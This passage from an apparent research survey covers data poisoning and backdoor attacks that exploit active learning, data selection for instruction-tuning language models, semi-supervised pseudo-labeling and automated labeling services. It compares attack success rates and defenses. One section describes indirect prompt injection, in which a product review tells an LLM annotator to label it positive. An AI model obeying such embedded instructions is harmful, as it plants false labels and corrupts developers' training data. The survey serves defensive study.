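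The attack had no trigger, and turning it into a backdoor would weaken it. A clean-label backdoor needs images from a single class. If annotators labeled every image that produces a list of zeros "dog", the classifier would soon become confident about such images and stop selecting them. The attacker might not need many more, since any later image altered to produce zeros would then be classified as a dog. But the attacker would have to calculate a new change for each later image, which took one to two minutes on a laptop processor.

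Once the images are in the training set, the strength of the backdoor depends less on what the attacker knows about the victim. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who supplies all the images for one class and knows nothing about the victim's model or the other classes. The attacker ran these images through a public pretrained network and put the trigger on the ones least similar to their 50 nearest neighbors. With the wave trigger on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack success rate was 50% when the images were chosen at random and 76% to 82% when they were chosen this way, depending on the pretrained network.

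All of those images went straight into training. An outsider could use the same method to choose which images to poison for an active learning pool, and each one that received a label would probably do more damage. However, the outsider would still have no reliable way to get them selected for labeling.

### Other ways of selecting data

ALA targets only uncertainty rules. Some acquisition functions select for diversity instead, and Zhi and colleagues expect that attacking these would need a different approach, perhaps based on distances between images in the model's feature space. One common diversity rule picks the item farthest from everything already labeled. If 50 images share a trigger and a class, they may lie close together, so the rule could pick one and then skip the rest because they are close to a labeled image. An attacker who knew the feature extractor, and knew it was fixed,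 could spread the images out, since Müller and Böttinger showed that small changes to an image can move its features a long way.

Most recent research on diversity covers other topics, such as how an attacker can use it to decide which items to poison (*Diversity Matters*, 2026) or how data selection can serve as a defense (*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, 2026). *Pick Your Poison* (2026), on language models, chooses poisoned items as a set instead of scoring each one separately, and suggests that the same approach would suit active learning. ALA optimizes each image separately, so it may not be the strongest attack available to someone with a copy of the model.

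The closest follow-ups concern the data used to fine-tune language models. Developers often collect more examples of instructions and responses than they want to train on, so they use a program to score the examples and keep the best. Whoever supplies an example writes both the instruction and the response, so there is no annotator. An attacker who supplies examples therefore controls what amounts to the label, which an attacker who only adds to an unlabeled pool cannot do.

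Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, had the attacker write several versions of each harmful example, score them with a replica of the selection program, and submit the best. They report how much selection concentrates the poison:

Concentration = poisoned share of the selected data ÷ poisoned share of the pool

The concentration equals the selection rate of the poisoned examples divided by the fraction of the pool that the developer keeps. In one test, the developer kept 15%, and the poisoned examples taught the model to refuse harmless requests. Picking the best-scoring versions of these examples raised the concentration from 1.21 to 6.07, or the selection rate from 18% to about 91%. The fine-tuned model then refused 94% of the test requests, up from none. For examples of insecure code, a different selection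 program selected every poisoned example, which gave the highest possible concentration, 6.67.

As with ALA, guessing the wrong rule made the attack much less effective. The program that favored the refusals selected none of the insecure code, and the one that let all of the code through gave the refusals no advantage. Unlike ALA, this attack carried over between models. When the attacker prepared false facts with an 8-billion-parameter model and the victim used a 32-billion-parameter one, the concentration was 7.07, or a selection rate of about 35% compared with 5% by chance. Both models came from the same family, so this was an easier test than ALA's, which used different architectures.

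Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, got a similar result with programs that rate the quality of text. They rewrote harmful examples in two stages, first to increase their effect on the model and then to raise their quality score. When the developer discarded 90% of the data, over 90% of the poisoned examples survived. The poisoned examples also kept an advantage under rating programs the attacker had not prepared for.

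The results probably differ from ALA's because the selection programs measure different things. Two programs that rate writing quality are likely to give a clear, detailed answer a high score, whichever model the developer is training. There is much less reason to expect two image classifiers to be uncertain about the same pictures. ALA's failure on other models therefore suggests some protection for uncertainty sampling, but not for data selection in general. Neither language-model study used a trigger, so the harm appeared on ordinary requests, where a developer has a better chance of noticing it.

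Ren and colleagues also tested a defense that ranks every example with two selection programs that tend to disagree, and judges each example by the worse of its two ranks. An example must therefore suit both programs, whereas David J. Miller and colleagues' random mixture requires an item to suit only the rule that is drawn. The defense removed all of the insecure code, even when the attacker knew about it and chose examples to suit both programs. In active learning, a developer could combine entropy with margin, which picked far fewer of ALA's images. This pairing might not work for long, because an attacker could search for images that satisfy both rules, such as those with a near tie between several classes.

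A second part of the defense checks whether one supplier's data is selected more often than chance would explain. This check would easily catch ALA if all 50 images came from one account, since about 45 were selected for labeling and chance would give 5. Splitting the images among several accounts makes the pattern harder to detect. When Ren and colleagues divided the poisoned examples among six suppliers, the more sensitive version of their test detected 48% of cases for false facts and 34% for insecure code.

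## Experiments comparing poisoning before and after selection

Double-Cross and ALA both poison images before selection, and focus mostly on getting those images selected. An attacker who can reach the images after selection doesn't need to do this. Mendez studied such an attacker in the Delft thesis, and also directly compared poisoning before and after selection. Poisoning after selection worked better, but the attacker who poisoned the pool probably had false labels too, which an outsider can't normally get.

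### Who can reach the selected batch

In Mendez's main threat model, the acquisition function chooses items without interference. The attacker then alters a small part of each batch before the model trains on it, and may control some of the labels. The attacker knows the model's architecture and how the developer trains it, but not its parameters. Mendez calls this a gray-box attacker, a term that other researchers use for an attacker who can see the model's confidence scores.

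Mendez considers this attack most relevant when a developer pays outsiders to collect or label data. A labeling company handles each batch before returning it with labels, so one dishonest employee could change both the images and the labels. Anyone who runs or has broken into the storage system could do the same to files awaiting training. Mendez also mentions medical imaging, where trusted specialists label the scans but an intruder could tamper with them afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar risk in datasets that combine material from several suppliers, where the attacker could be a supplier or someone who has taken over a supplier's storage.

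Active learning repeats this hand-off in every round, so a contractor gets many chances to interfere. A developer could detect altered images by recording a digital fingerprint of each one before sending the batch out and checking the fingerprints when it comes back. This wouldn't expose false labels or changes an intruder made before the developer recorded the fingerprints.

Mendez doubts that many attackers have this access and treats poisoning the pool as the more realistic attack. Poisoning after selection is still useful in an experiment because it guarantees that the model trains on the poisoned items.

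### A comparison with matched poisoning rates

To compare the two directly, Mendez trained two copies of a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. One selected images from a poisoned pool, while the other selected from a clean pool and had its batches poisoned afterwards. In each of 15 rounds, each network used the least-confidence rule to select 1,500 images for labeling. Mendez repeated the test with five random seeds.

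The images came from CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). Mendez used two triggers that cover the whole image. WaNet bends the image slightly by shifting its pixels, and LIRA adds a faint pattern designed to push the model toward the attacker's class.

The poisoning rate was 1% or 5%, measured as a share of the pool in one case and of each selected batch in the other. Under random selection, these would give the same number of poisoned images in training. The MNIST pool had 47,400 images, so a rate of 1% means 474 poisoned ones. The 15 rounds used 22,500 labels, which covers 47.5% of the pool:

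Before selection: 474 × 22,500 ÷ 47,400 = 225 poisoned images labeled

After selection: 1% × 1,500 = 15 per round, and 15 × 15 rounds = 225

The match doesn't depend on the size of the pool. GTSRB's smaller pool of 31,024 images would contain about 310 poisoned ones, and random selection would again pick about 225 of them. The comparison therefore isolates whether the acquisition function picks poisoned images more or less often than chance, and in which rounds. These are the attack success rates after the last round.

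| Dataset and trigger | Before, 1% | After, 1% | Before, 5% | After, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, WaNet | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, LIRA | 86.8% | 99.7% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 62.8% | 86.5% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| GTSRB, LIRA | 53.7% | 75.4% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 51.0% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, LIRA | 81.5% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 97.3% |

Poisoning after selection had a higher success rate than poisoning before selection in all 12 comparisons, averaging 93% against 77%. Its success rate also varied less between rounds. With WaNet on MNIST, the two attacks ended with similar success rates, but the rate for poisoning before selection swung between about 60% and 100% from round to round, while the rate for poisoning after selection stayed close to 100%.

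The individual figures are less certain than the overall direction. With LIRA on MNIST, for example, planting five times as many poisoned images in the pool lowered the success rate from 86.8% to 62.2%. Some of this drop may be due to which images the attacker happened to poison. In tests on a language model, *Pick Your Poison* found success rates from 3% to 80% across different sets with the same number of poisoned examples.

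Mendez suggests that the gap exists because uncertainty sampling skips poisoned images or picks them only occasionally. However, poisoning the pool reduced accuracy on clean images more than poisoning the batches did, again in all 12 comparisons. On the traffic signs, accuracy fell by 16 to 32 percentage points with a poisoned pool and by 9 to 14 points with poisoned batches. The poisoned images should have done less damage if the acquisition function had mostly skipped them, so another explanation is possible.

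The function may instead have picked many poisoned images early and few later. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they could have made up as many as 474 of the first 1,500 images picked, and at 5%, the whole batch. So much poison at once would hurt accuracy, and the backdoor might then fade during cleaner rounds, although ALA's backdoor survived 900 mostly clean labels. Mendez reports success rates but not how many poisoned images the function picked in each round, which would help settle the question.

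Mendez describes the effect on accuracy as small, but a loss of 16 points would be noticeable in a traffic-sign classifier. The poison may not explain all of it. In another experiment in the thesis, putting the same types of whole-image trigger into the selected batches of the same network lowered accuracy on traffic signs by at most 4.9 points, so the two experiments may have used different clean models for comparison.

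The pool attacker also did not try to get the poisoned images selected. When ALA tuned the images for selection, the CIFAR-10 backdoor worked almost as well under the entropy rule as when Zhi and colleagues forced every poisoned image into training. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore get most of the benefit of poisoning the selected batch by poisoning only the pool.

### Did the pool attacker have false labels?

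Mendez does not state which labels the poisoned images carried in the direct comparison, but the labels were probably false. The attacker used what the thesis calls "random" poisoning, which elsewhere means picking images at random and giving them the attacker's label. Mendez treats clean-label poisoning as a separate method.

In a separate clean-label experiment, Mendez put the LIRA trigger on correctly labeled traffic signs after selection. With up to 5% of the batch poisoned, the small network followed the trigger 21.6% of the time. In the direct comparison, the same network followed the trigger 53.7% of the time, although only 1% of the pool was poisoned and the poisoned images were not guaranteed to be selected. The higher rate would be surprising if the labels in the direct comparison were correct, so the results suggest that they were not all correct.

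An attacker who can falsify labels has a second power beyond controlling part of the pool. An outsider would need help from a dishonest annotator, or access to the labels, to do this.

The comparison can still show the effect of timing if both attackers had the same control over labels. But its success rates for poisoning before selection are probably higher than an outsider could achieve with honest annotators, because the outsider would have to use the weaker clean-label method.

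### Correct labels after selection

An attacker who poisons the batch and keeps the labels correct can add the trigger only to images from their chosen class, and the acquisition function determines how many of those are in the batch.

In the clean-label experiment, Mendez allowed the attacker to poison up to 2% or 5% of each 1,500-image batch (30 or 75 images). With ten equally common classes, a batch would contain about 150 images of the attacker's class, enough for either limit. With GTSRB's 43 classes, it would contain about 35 on average, less than half of the 75 allowed at the 5% limit, and fewer still if the class was rare. Uncertainty sampling can also reduce this number over time, because it stops selecting images from a class once the model classifies them confidently. In the MNIST experiment with ResNet, a larger network, the number of poisoned images fell in later rounds.

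With the WaNet trigger at the 5% limit, the attack success rate on the small network was 95.1% on MNIST and 92.5% on CIFAR-10, but only 43.7% on the traffic signs. On ResNet, the rate for the traffic signs was 27.4% with WaNet and 0.04% with LIRA. The shortage of images probably explains much of the low rates on the traffic signs, although traffic signs may also be harder to attack for other reasons.

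An attacker who works before selection can keep looking until they have enough images of the chosen class, as Zhi and colleagues' attacker did in the pool. An attacker with access to the batch knows its images have already been selected, but has only as many of that class as the batch contains. A contractor could get more by replacing other images in the batch with pictures of the chosen class, which Mendez's attacker does not do. The developer could notice the replacements by comparing the returned files with the originals.

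### Which images to poison

Mendez also tested whether the attacker should pick images from the batch at random or according to the model's confidence. This experiment used false labels and small visible triggers, such as a white square in the corner. It covered the same three datasets and three networks: the small one, ResNet and a larger design called Inception.

The attack succeeded more often when more images were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, with the small network and images picked at random, 5 poisoned images per round gave a success rate of 9%, about the rate expected from a trigger with no effect. The rate rose to 16% with 15 poisoned images per round, 38% with 25, and 73% with 75.

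Poisoning the images in the batch that the model was most confident about usually worked best, though the acquisition function had picked even these for low confidence. With 1,500 labels per round, this method had the highest success rate in 13 of 18 combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate. The figures below are for a poisoning rate of 5%, with the loss of accuracy on clean images in parentheses.

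| Dataset and network | Surest images | Random images | Least sure images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 89.8% (9.0 points) | 72.8% (1.9) | 33.1% (0.5) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 80.5% (32.0) | 18.7% (2.1) | 7.2% (1.1) |
| MNIST, ResNet | 97.5% (18.2) | 91.4% (0.3) | 19.4% (0.3) |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 94.6% (66.3) | 79.1% (13.1) | 45.5% (5.5) |

Some of these successes are not really backdoors. A model that has lost 66 points of accuracy may be predicting the attacker's class for nearly every image, with or without the trigger. The small network on CIFAR-10 is better evidence of a backdoor because it kept most of its accuracy. There were also exceptions. For Inception on the traffic signs, the images classified with the highest confidence gave the lowest attack success rate, 54.6%, compared with 72.1% for those classified with the lowest confidence.

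To use this method, the attacker has to rank the batch by the model's confidence. Knowing the architecture and training process isn't enough to reproduce that ranking exactly. The attacker would need the scores themselves, which some labeling software might display, or a substitute model that ranks the images in roughly the same way.

Mendez suggests that a model more firmly learns and retains examples it is confident about. Another explanation comes from Nguyen and colleagues' account of why false labels make backdoors so effective. A clear picture of a truck contains nothing that suggests an airplane, so if it is labeled "airplane", the trigger is the only useful clue to that label. An ambiguous picture might contain other features that fit the false label, and the model can learn those instead.

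By the same reasoning, an attacker in a clean-label attack should do the opposite and put the trigger on the least typical images of the chosen class. Nguyen and colleagues gained even more from this with a small patch than with the wave pattern. With the patch on 5% of one CIFAR-10 class, the success rate was 31% for random images and 86% to 90% for the least typical ones. On traffic signs with a wave trigger, the rate rose only from 48% to between 52% and 55%. Uncertainty sampling tends to collect difficult images, so it may help an attacker who has to rely on correct labels more than one who can falsify them.

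An attacker who uses false labels can also do better by spreading the poison across different kinds of images. *Diversity Matters* sorted the images outside the attacker's class into groups with similar features and poisoned the most typical image from each group. With 20 poisoned images out of CIFAR-10's 50,000, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 81.2% when the images were chosen at random, without reducing accuracy. That attacker could choose from the whole training set, while one with access to a single batch of 1,500 has fewer images to choose from but could use the same method in every round.

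### Splitting a trigger across rounds

An attacker who can reach every batch can also change the trigger during training. Mendez split the trigger into pieces 5 or 8 pixels wide and put only one piece on the images poisoned in each round. The test images carried all the pieces together. With 1% of each batch poisoned, the combined trigger worked on the small network for 76% to 89% of CIFAR-10 test images. Someone checking a single batch would not see the whole trigger, but Mendez did not test whether people or detection programs would miss the pieces.

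A second version used the whole trigger but made it stronger in each round. Mendez describes clear differences between this and a trigger of constant strength, but the thesis's tables give identical figures for the two, so one set is probably a copying mistake. For two of the three networks, the success rates for split triggers are also identical at 1,000 and 1,500 labels per round. The figures for the direct comparison of poisoning before and after selection don't repeat in this way.

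In the experiment with small visible triggers, most of the rise in attack success came in the first five to ten rounds. Mendez therefore recommends concentrating checks on the early batches. That would help against an attacker who has access from the start, but a contractor who joins later could still poison the batches that follow.

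## Evidence on the labeling step: human, dishonest and automatic annotators

Most of the simulated attacks took their labels from existing datasets, so no annotator had to decide what a poisoned image showed. A real attack by an outsider depends on that decision. The outsider can predict how honest human annotators will label a pool item but can't choose the label. When a program assigns the labels, whoever writes a pool item can sometimes choose its label too.

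### Honest annotators

In June 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested their Double-Cross images on paid annotators, attacking only their own model. They sent the images through SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's data labeling service, which passed them to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

They made two versions of a set of 500 ImageNet photographs, one with grey-box triggers and one with black-box triggers. The set had 100 photographs each of recreational vehicles (RVs), Rottweilers, crayfish, hummingbirds and great grey owls. In each version, 35 photographs from each of the first three classes had a trigger, or 210 across both versions. Three workers looked at each image and chose one of the five classes or "unsure".

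The workers gave 206 of the 210 images with triggers (98.1%) the label the attacker wanted. They marked the other four, all crayfish, as "unsure" rather than giving them a wrong class. They labeled 99.1% of the clean images correctly, so the triggers made little difference. With only 210 images with triggers, the true rate of wrong labels could still be as high as about 1.4%, but that would do little harm to the attack.

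The workers had an easy choice, though, because few people would mistake a Rottweiler for an owl. The model in the simulated attack sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. An annotator who had to tell similar breeds apart might make more mistakes when a pattern covers the coat. Small images are also harder to label. *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) cites a measurement in which people labeled only 93.91% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The SageMaker result is therefore weak evidence about ALA, which used images of that size and corrupted them more heavily.

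The test also recorded only the labels, not whether workers noticed the triggers. SageMaker's guidelines did not mention tampered images, and the researchers chose not to warn the workers. A worker who saw a strange pattern on an RV could only choose "RV" or "unsure". Some workers may well have seen one, because the triggers on the RVs were the strongest, at eight times the brightness of the generator's output. David J. Miller and colleagues had suggested letting annotators reject items they cannot classify, but that doesn't help when the item is still recognizable. A developer could add a button for reporting altered images. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues doubted that it would be easy to teach workers what to look for, since an attacker can change the pattern.

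All the images with triggers also passed SageMaker's default selection rule, but the researchers had made them for a simulation with a stricter rule. They did not retrain the model on SageMaker and relied on the simulation to show that images with these labels would create a backdoor. The test therefore confirmed the labeling step on a live service, but not the whole attack.

Nobody could repeat the test in the same form today, because Mechanical Turk, which The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* describes as paying people a few cents at a time, closed permanently on September 30, 2026. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's closure notice, Ground Truth customers can no longer use its workers. Ground Truth stopped accepting new customers on July 30, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*. Existing customers can still send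 images to their own staff or to a labeling company. Those annotators may work on the same project for weeks, which gives them a better chance of noticing a repeated pattern than someone who labels only a few images.

### Dishonest annotators

Lin and colleagues simulated a dishonest annotator. They reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, airplanes and frogs, and split the labeling among eleven annotators. Ten were honest but mislabeled 5% of images, while the eleventh labeled every airplane a frog. When the developer selected images at random, the classifier's accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%, no better than guessing, even with all 3,000 training images. The same classifier reached 89% without the attack.

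The effect is surprisingly large. If the annotators labeled equal shares of the images, the dishonest one would have mislabeled about 9% of the airplanes, and honest mistakes would have raised the total to about 14%. A network trained with 86% of airplanes labeled correctly should usually learn to recognize them. Lin and colleagues do not describe how they divided the images, so the dishonest annotator may have labeled far more than an eleventh of them.

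Their defense reached 89% accuracy under the same attack with about a third of the training images. It selects images unlike those already labeled and adds altered copies for extra training. It also checks the annotators:

1. The developer keeps a small, trusted set of labeled images that the attacker can't see.
2. After each round, the developer measures the new model's accuracy on this set.
3. If accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount, three other annotators relabel the latest batch.
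4. The developer discards any image on which the three disagree.
5. If they agree with each other but not with the original annotator, the developer trusts that annotator less.

The relabeling would waste some good data. If each person is right 93.91% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right about 83% of the time, so the developer would discard roughly 17% of the images in the batch. The larger problem for defending against backdoors is that relabeling starts only when accuracy falls. An annotator working with a backdoor attacker would mislabel only the images with the trigger, so accuracy on the trusted set would barely change.

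Collecting several labels for every image offers more protection. *Automate data labeling*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services, covers the part of Ground Truth that uses active learning, and according to a related page, the service can combine several workers' answers into one label. Suppose the acquisition function picks 45 poisoned images, and a majority of three annotators, drawn at random from eleven, decides each label. A lone accomplice could never outvote the two honest annotators, but would control about four of the labels if each image had only one annotator. Two accomplices would both be assigned to about 5% of the images, or two or three of the 45. With four accomplices, at least two would be assigned to 28%, or about 13.

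These calculations assume that annotators can't choose their tasks. In an open marketplace, one person might use several accounts or look for a particular developer's images. Lin and colleagues did not study collusion. They assumed that one annotator in eleven was dishonest, so their experiment doesn't show how often paid annotators cheat.

### When false labels arrive early

False labels can do more lasting damage in active learning than in ordinary training, because early labels affect which labels the learner requests later. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) studies this mathematically for a stream of items with two classes. In its model, an adversary can corrupt any label, and the learner isn't told when or how often this will happen.

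RobustCAL is a standard active learning algorithm that keeps a list of candidate classifiers. It requests a label only when the remaining candidates disagree about an item, and it periodically removes candidates that fit the labels badly. If an adversary corrupts the early labels, the algorithm may permanently remove the best classifier, and the learner then can't recover even if every later label is uncorrupted. A learner that sees all the labels would recover, as long as the corrupted ones became a smaller and smaller share of the total.

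Chen, Du and Jamieson proved that a slightly more lenient removal rule is enough if corruption never exceeds one-eighth of the items seen at any check. For corruption that arrives all at once, they designed an algorithm that never removes a candidate. When only bad-looking candidates disagree about an item, it requests the label less often instead of ignoring the item. The algorithm needs extra labels roughly in proportion to the number of corrupted ones, and its error satisfies:

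Error above the best classifier's ≤ target + 24 × corrupted labels ÷ items in the stream

With 10,000 corrupted labels in a stream of 100 million items, the last term is 0.24 percentage points. But the proof requires extremely long streams, with more than 70 million unlabeled items even for a target of 10 percentage points. The algorithm is also too slow for many kinds of classifier. The result is most useful for showing that early corruption need not ruin the classifier. A developer could protect against early corruption more simply by giving the first few batches to trusted annotators.

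The guarantee does not cover backdoors, because it limits the error on ordinary items, and a backdoor causes errors only on items with a trigger, which ordinary data may never contain. The adversary also controls the labels but not the items, the reverse of an outsider who submits images.

### When the model labels the pool itself

Semi-supervised learning removes most of the annotators. People label a small part of the data, sometimes only 40 images, and the model guesses labels for the rest. In FixMatch, a method that several attack studies have tested, the developer's program repeats these steps throughout training:

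1. The model trains on the few images that people labeled.
2. The model makes a prediction for a lightly altered copy of an unlabeled image, such as one flipped left to right.
3. If the model's confidence is above a set threshold, the program treats the prediction as the image's label. Otherwise it skips the image for now.
4. The model trains to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy, for instance one with distorted colors.

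Active learning sends people the images whose predicted labels are uncertain, but FixMatch trains on images with high-confidence predictions. An attacker targeting FixMatch therefore doesn't need to make images look uncertain.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an outsider can steer the model's guesses. The attack makes the model misclassify one chosen image, so it is not a backdoor. To have a particular dog classified as a bird, for example, the attacker takes a bird picture from the labeled set and uploads a series of blends:

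Blended image = (1 − α) × bird picture + α × dog picture

α rises from 0 to 1 across the series. A person has labeled the original bird, so the model learns to recognize it. The next image looks almost the same, so the model gives it the same label and trains on it, which makes the model more confident about the one after that. Eventually the model labels the unaltered picture of the dog "bird". A human annotator would have stopped this by labeling the last few images "dog".

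When Carlini poisoned 0.1% of the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, the attack on FixMatch succeeded in seven of eight trials. At 0.2%, it succeeded in all eight. The attacker had to know one of the labeled images. A modified attack that didn't require this knowledge succeeded in only four of eight trials, even at 1%, although the model still mislabeled the chosen image in the other four. Methods that made better use of unlabeled data were also easier to attack, probably because they spread labels more effectively.

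Carlini also found a defense. Each blend mainly influences its neighbors in the series, so the model's predictions for the blends change one after another. A program that looked for this pattern separated the poisoned images from the clean ones in every case where the attack had worked. The developer then has to retrain without the poisoned images, which doubles the training time. The defense might work less well against a backdoor attack, because the poisoned images can be ordinary pictures of one class, and many clean pictures also influence the model's predictions for them.

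### Backdoors without annotators

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, planted backdoors through labels the model had predicted. They used FixMatch with 250 labeled CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 500 unlabeled ones, all from the attacker's chosen class. Following Turner and colleagues, they changed the images to make them harder to classify and put a trigger in all four corners. They compared FixMatch with ordinary training, in which every poisoned image had its correct label.

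| Change to the image before adding the trigger | Attack success, correct labels | Attack success, labels guessed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 73.7% |
| Moderate | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Strong | Higher still | Attack failed |

The trigger worked surprisingly well on unchanged images when the model predicted the labels. A likely reason is that most pictures are hard at first for a model with only 250 labeled examples to classify, so the trigger is a useful clue. The backdoor's strength varied by class, though, and it was weak for automobiles and ships.

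Strong changes to the poisoned images prevented the model from classifying them correctly. It assigned them to many different classes, so the trigger was not linked to any one class, and the model learned to ignore it. Honest human annotators would have helped the attacker, because they could still recognize the images and give them all the same label.

Connor and Emanuele also tracked the guessed labels during training. At first the model assigned some of the poisoned images to other classes, and the attack success rate stayed low. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model assigned nearly all the poisoned images to the attacker's class. The backdoor had begun to influence the labels, which strengthened the backdoor further. Honest human annotators would prevent this feedback because the trigger wouldn't affect their answers.

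The attacker needed a well-trained model to calculate the changes, and Connor and Emanuele considered it unrealistic to have one when labeled data are scarce. They therefore tried blending each image with a picture from another class, which takes only a few example pictures. This also worked reliably when the other picture made up 40% of the blend, but failed at 60%. The trigger was easy to see in all these tests because the researchers wanted it to survive FixMatch's heavy alterations.

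### How much the attacker needs to know

Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023) argued in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* that researchers should assume a much weaker attacker when nobody inspects the data. Earlier studies gave the attacker detailed knowledge of the model or its training set because developers check labeled data carefully. An outsider is unlikely to have such knowledge and shouldn't need it to get images into an uninspected pool. The attacker in their paper knows the task and the training method but has no access to the model, its design or any of the training data.

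A retest of an earlier attack, DeHiB, showed how much an attacker gains from access to the labeled training images. DeHiB changes images from other classes so that the model labels them as the attacker's class, and then adds a trigger. With access to the labeled training images, it had a success rate of 35.8% against FixMatch. When the attacker had to use different images of the same kind, the rate fell to 0.9%. Both tests poisoned 0.2% of the training data. Without the labeled images, DeHiB still failed when the attacker poisoned 20 times as much.

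Shejwalkar and colleagues designed a much simpler attack. The attacker lays a faint grid over pictures of the chosen class. The grid repeats across the whole picture, so part of it survives when the training program crops the image or covers a patch. With 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, or 0.2% of the training data, the attack succeeded 88.1% of the time against FixMatch. Across four datasets and five training methods, the success rate ranged from 49.8% to 97.1%.

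In contrast, a trigger of four small squares succeeded only 10.1% of the time in the same FixMatch test. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that a trigger must cover the whole image, but Connor and Emanuele's success with a corner trigger suggests that a small one can also work if the attacker poisons more images. However, the grid attack became weaker as the poisoned share of the training data rose toward 0.5%, because the model gave some of the poisoned images other labels.

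Shejwalkar and colleagues are right that an outsider would rarely know which 40 or 100 images a developer had labeled. But their experiments made the attack somewhat easier than it would be under their threat model. They took the poisoned images from the same dataset as the clean ones, although the threat model assumes the attacker has no such data. An outsider's own photographs might differ enough that the model would label them less reliably.

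Their argument also depends on nobody inspecting the pool. Carlini points out that people can cheaply discard pictures that obviously don't belong, even when labeling everything would cost too much. This would remove some of the odd-looking blends but probably not a normal picture of a horse with a faint grid.

In active learning, people look at the items that the acquisition function selects and may never inspect the rest of the pool. If the developer also lets the model label the rest, an outsider's poisoned images can enter the training set in two ways. People label the ones that confuse the model, and the model labels the ones it is confident about. Only images with intermediate confidence might go unused, so the low selection rates that weakened ordinary triggers would matter much less.

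### Services that label the easy items

Ground Truth works similarly. It first sends a random sample to people and uses their labels to train and check a model. The model then labels the items for which its confidence is high, and people label some of the others. The service then retrains the model and repeats the process. AWS's *Bring your own model for Amazon SageMaker labeling workflows with active learning* describes the same division of labeling between people and model for customers who supply their own model, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did.

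In an example from AWS, people drew boxes around objects in 608 of 1,000 images and the model did the other 392, which reduced the cost from $260 to $189. For sorting images into classes, the service sets the confidence threshold so that at least 95% of the automatic labels are expected to match what people would have chosen. Because that figure is an average, the labels on a small group of poisoned images could be much less accurate without bringing it below 95%. If the model labels 6,000 images, up to 300 labels could be wrong and the service would still meet its target. That is six times the 50 poisoned images in the earlier example.

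The human labels used to set the threshold would probably not expose the problem. For a dataset of 10,000 images, Ground Truth sets aside 10%, or 1,000 images, for this check. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about five of them would be poisoned. Even if the model mislabeled all five, its measured accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues noted that an attacker could aim for high confidence instead of uncertainty, but did not test this. For a clean-label attack, the attacker could just upload clear pictures of the chosen class with a trigger added. Getting false labels would be more valuable but harder, because the model would have to be confidently wrong. An outsider can't normally query a model that exists only inside a labeling job, and DeHiB's poor results without the labeled data suggest that preparing the images on a substitute model is unreliable.

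AWS's documentation says that only human labels update the labeling model, which should stop a backdoor from reinforcing itself through automatic labels. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reported that in 2020 the service also retrained on automatic labels. Under either design, the automatic labels end up in the finished dataset, which the customer may use to train the final model.

### Language models as annotators

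When a language model does the labeling, as in some of the systems that *From Selection to Generation* covers, a pool item can contain instructions to the annotator. NIST's taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will later process. For example, an attacker could add a sentence to a product review telling any automated reader to classify the review as positive. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker has set a false label without access to the labeling system.

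This would let an attacker otherwise limited to clean-label poisoning use dirty-label poisoning, which is usually much more effective. The inserted sentence could also serve as the trigger. If it appears in many negative reviews labeled "positive", a classifier trained on them may learn to associate it with positive reviews, even if that classifier can't follow instructions. An attacker could test the attack on a publicly available language model before submitting anything. Its success rate would depend on which model the developer used and how well that model separated its instructions from the text it was labeling. The image experiments offer little guidance on this, because an image classifier has no instructions to follow.

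Cheap labels would remove one of the attacker's advantages. If the language model can label the whole pool, the developer doesn't need an acquisition function, so an attacker can't use one to concentrate the poison. In the earlier example, 50 poisoned items in a pool of 10,000 would make up 0.5% of the labeled data, instead of the 4.5% they reached with a selection rate of 90%. But all 50 would receive labels, perhaps without a person reading any of them.

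The developer could ask people to check a random sample of the automatic labels. If 50 of 10,000 labels are false because of the attack, a sample of 200 would contain one of them on average and would miss all of them about 37% of the time. Searching the pool for text addressed to an automated reader would take less work and could cover every item, although an attacker could reword the instructions to avoid a simple search.

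## Field evidence on how much of a data pool outsiders can write

Most of the simulated attacks poison between 0.1% and 5% of the pool or the training data. Whether an outsider could reach those shares in practice depends on where the developer gets the data. Researchers have measured how much of the web an attacker could alter and studied the files people submit to antivirus companies. Google has described organized abuse of Gmail's spam reports. None of this evidence comes from a system known to use active learning, but a pool could come from any of these sources.

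The share of a pool that outsiders write can be much larger than the share that one attacker can write. For example, users supply every item in a pool of uploaded advertisements, but an attacker with a few accounts would supply only a small part of it.

### Images and text from the web

Many large image datasets are just lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from the original websites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can buy a site's domain name after the owner stops paying for it, and then put different images at the old addresses.

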